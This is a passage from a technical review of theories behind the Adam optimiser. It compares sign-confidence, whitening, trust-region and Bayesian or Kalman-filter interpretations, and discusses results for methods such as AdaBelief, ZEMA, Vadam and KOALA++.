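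On the image problems, whether a method used the sign affected the results much more than damping did. Adam and signed momentum performed identically on CIFAR-100. Damping never made a method worse, and it clearly improved momentum SGD on CIFAR-100 and on the *War and Peace* text. Using the sign did not always help, since the two methods without it did better on *War and Peace* and eventually overtook the others in training loss on CIFAR-10. The sign also seemed to cause a known drawback of Adam. On CIFAR-100, Adam and signed momentum reached a much lower training loss than momentum SGD but a worse test accuracy, whereas M-SVAG improved on momentum SGD without losing test accuracy. Adam used its default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 throughout, so its damping factor was not based on a consistent variance estimate.

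These results expose a gap in the argument, which assumes the sign is a good target and explains only how much to damp it. Balles and Hennig studied when the sign might be a good target by analysing noisy quadratic losses. They found that sign steps do well when the noise is high, the curvature differs greatly between directions, and those directions line up with individual weights. If the directions are randomly oriented, this alignment nearly vanishes as the number of weights grows. They considered the evidence that real networks have these properties far from conclusive.

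A later experiment casts doubt on whether the damping has to match the noise. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) computed Adam's damping factors and then shuffled them randomly between weights. Each step kept the same overall amount of damping, but a weight with a noisy gradient could receive the factor computed for one with little noise. Performance stayed very similar to Adam's. If Adam worked by reducing steps where the sign is uncertain, shuffling should have made performance worse.

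This is hard to reconcile with Orvieto and Gower's finding that no constant could replace $\sigma^2$ in their language models. The two results would be compatible if the damping helps through changes in its overall level during training, since shuffling preserves those changes but using a constant removes them. The results could also differ because the experiments used different networks. Shuffling the factors of a well-tuned, equal-rate Adam on a language model would help to decide between these explanations.

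### Whitening

Parshakova and colleagues start from the risk of taking a large step in a noisy direction by accident. They propose to whiten the gradient, which means multiplying it by the inverse square root of its covariance so that every coordinate has unit variance. For a single coordinate, whitening means dividing by $\sigma$, and the resulting step is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

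Parshakova and colleagues call this method Centered Adam because its denominator measures spread around the mean, while Adam's $\sqrt v$ measures spread around zero. Balles and Hennig had already used this difference to argue against a common informal explanation of Adam as approximate whitening. Parshakova and colleagues accept that Adam doesn't fit the whitening formula exactly, and change the optimiser to fit it.

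To illustrate the benefit of whitening, Parshakova and colleagues minimise $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ in two dimensions, with noise variances of 0.1 and 100. After tuning both learning rates, plain SGD makes large, erratic moves in the noisy direction, while the whitened version progresses more steadily. The example supports taking smaller steps in noisier coordinates, but it doesn't show that the right divisor is $\sigma$ rather than, say, $\sigma^2$. Requiring the step to have unit variance gives $\sigma$, as does requiring that it not depend on the scale of the loss, but neither requirement explains why such a step should reduce the loss fastest. A square root can also be derived differently, from a filter over the network's weights. Parshakova and colleagues describe their justification as mostly empirical.

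Centered Adam is nearly the same as an older optimiser. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *AdaBelief Optimizer*, divide $m$ by the square root of

$$s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t - m_t)^2$$

They treat $m$ as a prediction of the next gradient. If the observed gradient is close to the prediction, AdaBelief trusts it and takes a large step, and if not, it takes a small one. To connect the two methods, set both decay rates to $\beta$ and recall that $g_t - m_t = \beta(g_t - m_{t-1})$. Multiplying the variance update by $\beta$ then gives

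$$\beta\sigma_t^2 = \beta\,(\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2) + (1-\beta)\,\beta^2(g_t-m_{t-1})^2 = \beta\,(\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2) + (1-\beta)(g_t-m_t)^2$$

This is AdaBelief's recursion, so $s_t = \beta\sigma_t^2$ if the equality holds at initialisation. Centered Adam with learning rate $\alpha$ therefore takes the same steps as AdaBelief with learning rate $\sqrt\beta\,\alpha$, ignoring bias correction and $\varepsilon$. For $\beta = 0.9$, the learning rates differ by about 5%. The equivalence doesn't hold for AdaBelief's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999.

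Zhuang and colleagues compare AdaBelief with Adam on the loss $|x|+|y|$, starting far from the minimum in $x$ and close to it in $y$. The gradient in $x$ has the same value at every step, while the gradient in $y$ alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. Adam's $v$ equals one in both coordinates because squaring removes the sign. AdaBelief's $s$ approaches zero in $x$ and one in $y$, so its steps in $x$ grow. Adam also moves further in $x$ than in $y$, since its average gradient in $y$ is close to zero, but its step in $x$ can't exceed the learning rate.

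AdaBelief's step in $x$ has no such limit. As the variance estimate $s$ goes to zero, $m/\sqrt s$ goes to infinity, and only a small constant that AdaBelief adds to $s$ at every step prevents this. With a constant of $10^{-8}$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $s$ settles at $10^{-5}$ and the step at about 316 times the learning rate. Zhuang and colleagues think an ideal optimiser would take the larger step. That may be true far from the minimum, but the constant that determines the step's size is there for numerical safety and has no statistical meaning.

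Exactly constant gradients are rare, but the problem also arises with gradients that change smoothly. Without sampling noise, $\sigma$ reflects only the gradient's drift, so at $\beta = 0.95$ a gradient that changes by 0.1% per step gives a ratio $m/\sigma$ of about fifty, and a slower change gives a larger one. Adam's step would be just under one, because dividing $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2+\sigma^2}$ keeps the result from exceeding one in magnitude.

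The two rules also give different steps when gradients are large and reliable. Suppose two coordinates have the same noise, $\sigma = 1$, and mean gradients of 10 and 100. Adam moves both weights by nearly the same amount, as a sign method would. Whitening moves the second ten times as far as the first and so preserves the direction of the mean gradient, which Zhuang and colleagues count as an advantage over Adam.

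These differences seem not to matter in language-model training. Parshakova and colleagues trained GPT-small (124 million parameters) and GPT-medium (353 million) on the FineWeb dataset, using about twenty tokens per parameter. Adam and Centered Adam reached almost the same final validation loss at every learning rate they tried. The researchers suggest that we may not need to explain Adam if a near-copy with a simpler interpretation performs as well, though they leave open whether this holds for larger models.

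The tie is weaker evidence for whitening than it seems. Centered Adam's step is $\sqrt{1+z^2}$ times Adam's, so they differ by at most 12% wherever $|z|$ is below 0.5. If noise dominates most coordinates during training, as is plausible, any function roughly proportional to $z$ near zero should perform about as well. In that case, we can't tell from the experiment whether Adam works because it whitens or because it shrinks steps whose sign is uncertain. Training with very large batches, where noise is low, would distinguish the two functions much better.

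### A trust region

Orvieto and Gower also describe Adam geometrically. Suppose that the optimiser may change a weight by at most $r$, and within that limit chooses the change $\Delta$ that lowers the loss most according to $m$:

$$\min_\Delta\; m\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\Delta| \le r$$

The solution is $\Delta = -r\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$. The permitted interval is called a trust region, because it is the range over which the optimiser relies on its estimate of the slope. A fixed radius gives Signum. A radius of

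$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/m^2}} = \frac{|z|}{\sqrt{1+z^2}}$$

gives Adam, so Orvieto and Gower interpret Adam as a sign method whose trust region expands towards one as the signal-to-noise ratio grows.

This describes the step accurately but doesn't explain it. Any update that moves a weight against the sign of $m$ solves the same problem if we set $r$ to the size of the update. A radius of $|z|$ gives Centered Adam, $|m|$ gives momentum SGD, and $|\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)|$ gives the exact sign-confidence rule. It seems reasonable that the radius should grow with $z$, but many functions do that, and the geometry gives no reason to choose Adam's.

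Orvieto and Gower's evidence for an adaptive radius comes from a quadratic problem with nine weights in three blocks. They built two versions with the same set of curvatures. In the first, every block mixed large and small curvatures. In the second, the magnitude of the curvatures differed between blocks, as it does between groups of weights in a transformer. Tuned Adam clearly beat tuned SGD on the second version, and Signum came in between. Adam's variance estimate differed between blocks and changed over time, and replacing it with a constant removed the advantage. This supports varying the radius by block and over time, but they did not compare Adam's radius with other increasing functions of $z$.

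A trust region explains more if we fix its limit in advance. Suppose the optimiser multiplies each incoming gradient $g$ by a positive number $c$, and we want the largest $c$ for which the mean square of $cg$ is at most one. This is $c = 1/\sqrt{\mathbb E[g^2]}$, which we can estimate as $1/\sqrt v$ using the running average $v$ of squared gradients. Averaging the gradients rescaled by that $c$ gives $m/\sqrt v$, which is Adam's step, including the square root. This criterion limits how far individual gradients can move the weight, without a separate estimate of the noise variance. It gives a simple rationale for Adam's denominator, but doesn't show that limiting the mean square is the best policy.

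### ZEMA: sign confidence within each batch

Adam first averages gradients over time and then turns the averages into something like a sign confidence. ZEMA, the optimiser that Dadsetan and colleagues propose, reverses the order. For each weight and each batch of $B$ examples, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every example separately, and take the mean $\bar g$ and its standard error $\sigma_{\bar g} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_n (g^{(n)}-\bar g)^2}$.
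2. Form $z = \bar g/\sigma_{\bar g}$, limited to the range from −10 to 10.
3. Convert it to a signed confidence $u$, using either $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ or Adam's $z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$.
4. Update the running average $\hat u = \beta\hat u_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)u$, and move the weight by $-\alpha\hat u$.

The fourth step follows from the Bernoulli version of the KL-regularised objective, which averages probabilities. Averaging $u$ is equivalent because $u = 2\rho-1$. ZEMA stores only $\hat u$ for each weight, whereas Adam stores $m$ and $v$. ZEMA also avoids Adam's mismatch between the noise of one gradient and the sign of an average, because $z$ compares a batch gradient with that gradient's own standard error.

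However, the average $\hat u$ does not measure the total evidence about the sign. If ten independent batches each indicate a 60% chance that the gradient is positive, their average is still 60%, but pooling them would give about 79%, assuming a fixed true gradient and Gaussian noise. Dadsetan and colleagues compared averaging confidences with several rules that accumulate evidence more fully, using a model with 9.3 million parameters. Averaging confidences gave a perplexity of 6.39, averaging $z$ before converting it gave 7.17, adding up log-odds gave 7.58, and a rule modelled on the Kalman filter gave 8.01. AdamW reached 6.26. These runs used one seed and stopped after 2,000 updates, but the rules closest to Bayesian accumulation performed worst. The researchers' explanation is that averaging bounded confidences cancels coordinates whose sign changes between batches, and that the other rules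 partly undo this cancellation.

#### Cost

Ordinary training adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch as it computes them, which loses the information about their spread. A direct implementation of ZEMA that recovers this information takes 59% longer per step than AdamW. A faster one computes the sums of squares without storing every example's gradient and overlaps communication with computation, which reduces the overhead to 4.6% in timings of individual steps. The fastest version that completed a whole training run took 8.1% longer. The variance estimate can also use only part of the batch, and 8 of 256 examples were enough to keep the final perplexity within the variation between seeds.

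ZEMA halves the number of optimiser values stored for the weights it updates. In the pretraining experiments, those weights made up 52% of the model, because AdamW still updated the embeddings, the output head and the normalisation parameters. The total optimiser state therefore fell by 26%, from 324 million values to 239 million, and peak memory fell by about 5%.

#### Fine-tuning and pretraining results

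For fine-tuning, Dadsetan and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. They compared two versions of ZEMA with AdamW on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two tasks, generating text from structured data and summarising dialogues. AdamW had lower perplexity in all sixteen comparisons, but by only 0.009 to 0.047, or at most 0.7%. Six of the gaps were too small to distinguish from variation between seeds.

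In pretraining they copied Orvieto and Gower's setup with 160 million parameters and 3.2 billion tokens, using three seeds per optimiser.

| Optimiser | Values stored per weight it updates | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1 | 20.14 |
| ZEMA with the error function | 1 | 22.18 |
| ZEMA with Adam's function | 1 | 22.36 |
| AdamW | 2 | 22.79 |
| Signum | 1 | 25.25 |
| RMSprop | 1 | 26.71 |

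ZEMA with the error function beat AdamW by 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.16. ZEMA used AdamW's learning rate, so tuning the rate for ZEMA might increase the lead. But Dadsetan and colleagues took that rate from the original study and did not retune it for AdamW after changing the dataset. Their AdamW result was 0.93 worse than the published one, a larger gap than the one between ZEMA and AdamW.

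The ranking also depends on when training stops. AdamW led by 21 perplexity points after 0.26 billion tokens, and ZEMA overtook it at about 1.1 billion. In a longer experiment with the 9.3-million-parameter model on simple stories, ZEMA again started behind and then moved ahead, but finished level with AdamW.

#### Does ZEMA find the right sign more often?

Dadsetan and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism directly by checking how often each optimiser's update agreed in sign with a gradient computed on 256 held-out sequences. Both optimisers received the same batches at the same weights, so differences in their training paths couldn't affect the comparison. On the output head, ZEMA agreed about 62–64% of the time after the first check, and AdamW 52–54%. On an attention matrix in the first layer, the two didn't differ reliably. On LoRA matrices, both were close to 50%, which is chance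 level.

The clear improvement in sign recovery was therefore on the output head. AdamW, not ZEMA, updated that layer in the pretraining runs, so the improvement can't explain ZEMA's lower perplexity. Dadsetan and colleagues limit their claim about sign recovery to the output head and don't propose it as a general mechanism.

The method also loses its damping when batches are very large, because for a fixed nonzero gradient $z$ grows with the square root of the batch size and $u$ becomes the plain sign. Adam's $v$ still includes the gradient's variation from one step to the next, which can't be measured from a single batch. Leaving out this variation did not raise the final pretraining perplexity at a batch size of 256. ZEMA's results at that size suggest that an optimiser can match Adam without tracking a variance over time, so the Gaussian objective $J$ is not the only way to obtain a useful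 measure of noise.

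## The same idea applied to the network's weights

Using the Gaussian objective to estimate the gradient's distribution gives two averages but does not determine the step. Estimating the weights instead does determine it, because the optimiser moves each weight to its new estimate. Each batch is then evidence about where a good value for the weight lies.

### The objective and its two conditions

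Take a single weight $w$. Before a batch arrives, its distribution $q_{\text{old}}$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and precision $S_{\text{old}}$, where precision means one over the variance. Let $\ell(w)$ be the negative log-likelihood of the batch as a function of the weight. The new distribution is the Gaussian $q$, with mean $\mu$ and precision $S$, that minimises

$$\mathbb E_q[\ell(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{old}})$$

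This is Zellner's form of Bayes' rule with the search restricted to Gaussians, so the new distribution comes first in the KL divergence.

To differentiate the first term, Khan and Rue use two standard identities for Gaussians. The derivative of $\mathbb E_q[\ell]$ with respect to the mean is $\mathbb E_q[\ell']$, and its derivative with respect to the variance is $\tfrac12\mathbb E_q[\ell'']$. The second term is

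$$\frac12\left[\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S} + S_{\text{old}}(\mu-\mu_{\text{old}})^2 - 1 - \log\frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S}\right]$$

Setting both derivatives of the sum to zero gives

$$\mathbb E_q[\ell'] + S_{\text{old}}(\mu-\mu_{\text{old}}) = 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_q[\ell''] + \tfrac12\,(S_{\text{old}} - S) = 0$$

and therefore

$$S = S_{\text{old}} + \mathbb E_q[\ell''], \qquad \mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{old}}^{-1}\,\mathbb E_q[\ell']$$

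The precision grows by the average curvature of the loss, so a batch whose loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum leaves less uncertainty about the weight. For a whole network, $\ell''$ becomes the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. If $q$ has a diagonal covariance, the update uses only the Hessian's diagonal, and the formulas above apply to each weight.

These formulas aren't yet an algorithm, because the averages on the right are over the new $q$, which we are trying to find. With a quadratic loss we can still solve them by hand. In the Kalman example from the background section, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and an observation of 2 has noise variance 1. So $\ell(w) = \tfrac12(2-w)^2$ plus a constant, with $\ell' = w-2$ and $\ell'' = 1$. The new precision is $1+1 = 2$, so the variance is 1/2. The new mean satisfies $\mu = 0 - (\mu - 2)$, so $\mu = 1$. The Kalman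 filter gave the same mean and variance.

For other losses, the two conditions usually have to be solved numerically. Suppose the observation is a count of 2 from a Poisson distribution with average $e^w$, and the prior is the same as before. Then $\ell(w) = e^w - 2w$ plus a constant, and both conditions contain $\mathbb E_q[e^w]$, which depends on both the new mean and the new variance. The numerical solution has a mean of about 0.327 and a variance of about 0.374.

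### One natural-gradient step

A natural-gradient step limits how far a probability distribution moves, as measured by KL divergence, whereas an ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move. Khan and Rue build their Bayesian learning rule from natural-gradient steps, and one such step gives an explicit approximation to the two conditions.

The step keeps the KL term but replaces the expected loss with its tangent at $q_{\text{old}}$, taken in the mean parameters $\mu$ and $\mu^2 + 1/S$. In these coordinates the derivative of the KL term is the change in the natural parameters, $S\mu$ and $-S/2$. The minimum is then

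$$S = S_{\text{old}} + \mathbb E_{\text{old}}[\ell''], \qquad \mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - S^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[\ell']$$

The step now takes all the averages over the old distribution and divides by the new precision instead of the old one. For a quadratic loss, the expected loss is already linear in the mean parameters, so the step is exact. The Kalman example again gives a precision of 2 and a mean of $0 + \tfrac12\times 2 = 1$. Abdi, Sun and Pan (2025) prove in *Bayesian Natural Gradient Fine-Tuning of CLIP Models via Kalman Filtering* that the standard Kalman update always has this form. In the Poisson example, the step gives a variance of 0.378, which is nearly right, but a mean of 0.133, less than half of the correct 0.327.

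Without forgetting, the precision keeps growing and the steps shrink towards zero. If the filter first multiplies the old precision by $\beta$, as in the gradient model, we can define $s = (1-\beta)S$ and write the step as

$$s = \beta s_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb E[\ell''], \qquad \mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - (1-\beta)\,\frac{\mathbb E[\ell']}{s}$$

So $s$ is a running average of curvature, and the update is a smoothed version of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the second derivative. The learning rate is no longer chosen separately, because it equals $1-\beta$, the newest batch's weight in the average.

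Khan and Rue derive the same two formulas for a different reason. They approximate one fixed posterior, given the entire dataset, and each iteration moves $q$ part of the way towards it. The factor $\beta$ comes from the entropy of $q$ in Zellner's objective, so it reflects the size of an optimisation step, not how quickly old data becomes outdated.

### From curvature to squared gradients

*Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* (Khan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a series of practical optimisers. Instead of averaging over $q$, each optimiser draws one set of weights from $q$, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update $\mu$. The methods differ in how they estimate the curvature and in what they divide by. Here $c$ is the precision of a Gaussian prior on the weights, divided by the number of training examples $N$, and it also produces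 weight decay.

| Method | What $s$ averages | Momentum | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VON | Diagonal of the Hessian | No | $s + c$ |
| VOGN | Squared gradients of single examples | No | $s + c$ |
| Vprop | Squared gradient of the whole batch | No | $\sqrt s + c$ |
| Vadam | Squared gradient of the whole batch | Yes | $\sqrt s + c$ |

VON follows the derivation most closely, but a network's loss can curve downwards, which could make the estimated variance negative. VOGN avoids this by using squared gradients, which are never negative, but like ZEMA it needs a separate gradient for every example. RMSprop and Adam square the batch gradient instead, which is much simpler.

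If we make only that substitution, the result is

$$v = \beta v_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,g^2, \qquad \mu = \mu_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,\frac{g}{v + c}$$

The weight model therefore divides by a mean square, without taking its root. Khan and colleagues say they add the square root to bring the update close to RMSprop. The root doesn't change where the algorithm can stop, because the step is zero whenever its numerator is zero, but it does change the path. Vadam uses the root only in the step, which it divides by $\sqrt s + c$. It still draws its random weights with variance $1/(N(s+c))$, as the Gaussian model requires.

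Khan and colleagues also add momentum. The natural-gradient step uses only the current gradient, so they add a fraction of the previous change in the natural parameters, which becomes Adam-like momentum after some approximation. The two models therefore explain different parts of Adam. The gradient model produces both of Adam's averages but no step. The weight model produces a step with a running average in its denominator, but it doesn't produce the momentum or the square root.

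How good an estimate of curvature is the squared batch gradient? Khan and colleagues prove that for batches of $M$ examples drawn from $N$, its expected value is

$$\omega\,h + (1-\omega)\,\bar g^2, \qquad \omega = \frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}$$

where $h$ is the average squared gradient of single examples and $\bar g$ is the full-data gradient. With one example per batch, $\omega = 1$ and the estimate matches VOGN's on average. With 100 examples out of 50,000, $\omega$ is about 0.01, so 99% of the weight falls on $\bar g^2$. Near a minimum, where $\bar g$ vanishes, the estimate is about a hundred times too small. Khan and Rue mention this dependence on batch size as something the root takes care of, but multiplying $v$ by $M$ would correct it near a minimum without a root.

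In experiments on a small medical dataset, Vadam's approximation to the posterior improved as the batch size fell, which is consistent with the theorem. At one example per batch it came close to VOGN's, and the remaining difference comes from the square root in Vadam's update. The experiments used logistic regression and networks with a single hidden layer and aimed for good uncertainty estimates, so they provide little evidence about how fast Vadam would train a large model.

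### Ollivier's equivalence

Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proves an exact link between filtering and optimisation. His natural gradient concerns a different distribution from Khan and Rue's. Theirs measures changes in $q$, the distribution over weights, while his measures changes in the network's predictions. The relevant matrix is the Fisher information, which for one weight is

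$$F(w) = \mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid w)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid w)}{\partial w}\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over outputs $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. The online algorithm keeps a running average $J$ of this quantity and divides by it:

$$J_t = (1-\gamma_t)J_{t-1} + \gamma_t F_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t J_t^{-1} g_t$$

The filter in question is the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems by linearising them around the current estimate. Ollivier shows that the two algorithms produce identical weights at every step under these conditions:

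- The network's output is the mean parameter of an exponential family. This covers regression with Gaussian noise and classification with predicted class probabilities.
- The filter treats the weights as constants, with no process noise.
- Both rates are $\eta_t = \gamma_t = 1/(t+1)$, and $J_0$ is the inverse of the filter's initial covariance.
- The algorithm updates $J$ before it updates the weights.

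The Kalman example satisfies all four. Starting from $J_0 = 1$, the first step has $\eta_1 = \tfrac12$ and $F = 1$, so $J_1 = 1$ and the weight moves to $0 + \tfrac12\times 2 = 1$. The filter's precision is $(t+1)J_t = 2$, as before.

For a neural network, the two equivalent algorithms both approximate Bayes' rule. The extended filter uses the Gauss–Newton form of the curvature, which ignores the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, finds that this approximation turns the network locally into a linear model. Both algorithms also need a full matrix over all the weights, which is far too large for a modern network. The proof doesn't apply to Adam, which keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, replaces $F$ with squared gradients and takes a square root.

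A learning rate of $1/(t+1)$ is often too slow in practice. Ollivier proves a version for other rates, in which a constant learning rate $\eta$ corresponds to a filter that multiplies the weight of past data by $1-\eta$ at every step. This agrees with the earlier result that the learning rate should equal $1-\beta$. He recommends setting the two equal only as a starting point, because $J$ contains many more numbers than the gradient, and a stable estimate of it may require a longer memory. Adam's defaults of $\alpha = 0.001$ and $1-\beta_2 = 0.001$ match the rule only by coincidence, since Adam divides by a square root, which gives $\alpha$ a different meaning.

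Forgetting also erases the prior. To prevent that, Ollivier adds the prior back at each step, which pulls the weights towards the prior mean and adds a constant to the Fisher matrix. The pull is weight decay, and the constant plays a similar role to Adam's $\varepsilon$. The prior also supplies both terms in Vadam.

### The empirical Fisher objection

Kingma and Ba described Adam's $v$ as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. But Adam computes its gradients from the labels in the dataset, whereas the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model. The version with real labels is called the empirical Fisher. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the Fisher matrix as a measure of curvature.

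The Kalman example shows what can go wrong. At the old mean of 0, the gradient for an observation $y$ is $-y$. The true curvature is 1, and the squared gradient is $y^2$. If $y$ really comes from the model's prediction at $w = 0$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then $y^2$ also averages 1. For any particular observation the two can be far apart:

| Observation | Kalman mean | Kalman variance | Mean using $g^2$ | Variance using $g^2$ |
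|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With squared gradients, a very surprising observation hardly moves the estimate and leaves it with a tiny variance, even though this is when the old estimate is least reliable. Averaging over many batches would smooth out random surprises, but it wouldn't help if the weight is far from its best value, because then every observation is surprising in the same direction.

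A common argument for using the empirical Fisher in place of the true Fisher is that the two converge near a minimum. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) reply that this requires a model that can match the true distribution of the data, and enough data relative to the model's capacity. A large network can be flexible enough to match the distribution but have too little data for its capacity. If it fits every training example almost perfectly, every individual gradient is close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally isn't. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee a good approximation either. In their logistic-regression examples, the two Fisher matrices were similar only for the model whose assumptions matched the data, which classified 73% of points correctly, while the mismatched models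 classified at least 85% correctly.

Another defence is that the empirical Fisher has the formal structure of a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. Kunstner and colleagues accept this but show that the structure brings none of the usual accuracy. For least squares with residuals $r_n$ and network outputs $f_n$, the two quantities for one weight are

$$\text{Fisher} = \sum_n (f_n')^2, \qquad \text{empirical Fisher} = \sum_n r_n^2\,(f_n')^2$$

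As the fit improves, the residuals shrink and the first quantity approaches the true curvature, while the second approaches zero.

Far from a minimum, the problem is step size, because dividing a gradient by its own square makes the step smaller as the gradient gets larger. Kunstner and colleagues compared the two matrices on linear models, using the whole dataset at every step to remove sampling noise. The empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset. On another, its steps had roughly the right direction but the wrong size, and on the Boston housing regression they sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. The models are deliberately simple because one counterexample is enough to show that the general argument fails, but they don't measure how badly it fails in a large network.

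### Replies to the objection

Adam's square root avoids the problem with step size. If we multiply the loss by $k$, the gradient and the true curvature both grow by a factor of $k$, so a Newton step stays the same. Squared gradients grow by $k^2$, so dividing the gradient by them shrinks the step by a factor of $k$, while dividing by their root leaves it unchanged. Kunstner and colleagues grant this, but add that the root takes Adam even further from natural gradient descent. *Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) instead treats Adam as a relaxed form of natural gradient descent and focuses on the need for the root. Calling Adam a relaxation doesn't answer the objection that squared gradients may fail to track curvature.

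Other researchers drop the square root and improve the curvature estimate. Online Gauss–Newton (OGN) is VOGN without the random weights, and it divides by an average of squared single-example gradients. Khan and Rue cite experiments by Osawa and colleagues (2019) in which OGN performed about as well as Adam, even at large scale. In the same experiments, VOGN matched Adam and gave better uncertainty estimates. Earlier Bayesian methods had done poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experiments also used momentum, batch normalisation, data augmentation and learning-rate schedules, so they don't test the derived update on its own.

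This is good evidence that an optimiser can train large image networks without a square root, but it doesn't refute Kunstner and colleagues. An average of squared single-example gradients is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, so their objection applies to OGN as well. OGN avoids only the extra distortion from squaring a batch average. A stricter remedy is to compute the true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of computation, and they suspect that few people do this because convenient software is lacking.

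Kunstner and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the success of squared gradients that doesn't involve curvature. The mean square of a random single-example gradient includes its variance, so it contains information about noise. In one dimension, their noise-reducing multiplier is the damping factor that Balles and Hennig had derived for SGD, which is the squared mean gradient divided by the mean square, with no square root. The numerator cancels the bad scaling. On this account, the empirical Fisher belongs to the gradient model after all, and its name is a historical accident. Kunstner and colleagues note that estimating the full-matrix version from small batches is an unsolved problem.

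### Optimisers as filters

Conversely, *Implicit Maximum a Posteriori Filtering via Adaptive Optimization* (Bencomo, Snell and Griffiths, 2023) replaces the update step of a Bayesian filter with a few steps of an optimiser. The optimiser starts at the predicted state and lowers the negative log-likelihood of the new observation. The method has no explicit prior, but stopping early keeps the estimate near the predicted state, which has the same effect as a prior.

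For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the update matches the Kalman filter exactly if the learning rate is right. In one dimension, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1, the correct rate for $K$ steps is $1 - 2^{-1/K}$. One step needs a rate of 0.5, which moves the estimate in the running example from 0 to 1. Two steps need a rate of 0.293, which moves the estimate from 0 to 0.586 and then to 1. Conversely, the learning rate and number of steps imply a prior variance. Ten steps at a rate of 0.1 imply a prior variance of about 1.87, while a single step at that rate implies about 0.11.

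For nonlinear systems, Bencomo and colleagues rely on experiments. They report that optimisers such as Adam match or outperform classical filters on standard tasks and can adapt the weights of an image network over time. Their settings seem quite different from those of ordinary training. In a one-dimensional test, Adam took 50 steps per observation with both decay rates at 0.1, so its averages depended almost entirely on the last few steps. The method keeps only a point estimate, and the user chooses the implied prior by tuning the optimiser. The experiments show that optimisers make useful filters, but they don't establish that Adam's formula follows from a particular prior.

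### Kalman-based optimisers

Several recent optimisers use the Kalman equations directly. *KOALA++* (Xia, Davtyan and Favaro, 2025) treats the weights as the hidden state and the batch loss as the observation. Because the loss is a scalar, computing the Kalman gain requires a division instead of a matrix inverse. The full covariance $P$ is still too large to store, so KOALA++ stores one vector, the product of the gradient and $P$, and updates it recursively. One term in the recursion requires an older covariance, which the method replaces with the smallest matrix consistent with the stored vector.

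In the simplest case, where every weight has the same variance $p$ (including process noise) and the weights are uncorrelated, the step is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta L\,\frac{p\,g}{p\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + R}$$

where $L$ is the batch loss and $R$ the observation noise. The denominator contains a squared gradient and no root. The extra factor $L$ makes up for this, since multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the step unchanged as long as $R$ is small. However, the "observation" is partly an invention. The filter compares the current loss with a target of $(1-\eta)L$, and the user chooses $\eta$. One image-classification test started with $\eta = 2$, which put the target at minus the current loss, a value that the real loss could never reach. So KOALA++ still has a learning rate to tune, whereas a Kalman filter with a fully specified model would not.

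Xia and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images, with three random seeds. The table lists some of their test errors in per cent. KOALA-M is an earlier method that assumes a simpler covariance.

| Task, network and epochs | SGD | Adam | KOALA-M | KOALA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 | 5.63 | 7.09 | 6.34 | 5.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 100 | 6.19 | 6.43 | 8.00 | 5.28 |
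| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 200 | 4.91 | 5.74 | 8.16 | 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 100 | 25.05 | 24.95 | 22.34 | 22.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 200 | 22.06 | 24.44 | 21.01 | 21.35 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet-50, 200 | 22.47 | 24.07 | 20.73 | 20.33 |

KOALA++ clearly beats Adam throughout. On CIFAR-10 it also beats plain SGD by about one percentage point after 100 epochs with the two larger networks, but after 200 epochs it leads by at most 0.2 points with any network. The richer covariance helps a great deal on CIFAR-10 but much less on CIFAR-100, where the older method wins one comparison. In a separate test of eleven optimisers on CIFAR-100, AdamW had an error of 27.23% and KOALA++ 22.10%. Xia and colleagues took the settings for the rival methods from the original papers, so tuning may explain part of that gap. These tests also use image networks, on which SGD does well, rather than language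 models, on which Adam has its largest advantage. Xia and colleagues report that KOALA++ also matches or exceeds existing optimisers on language modelling.

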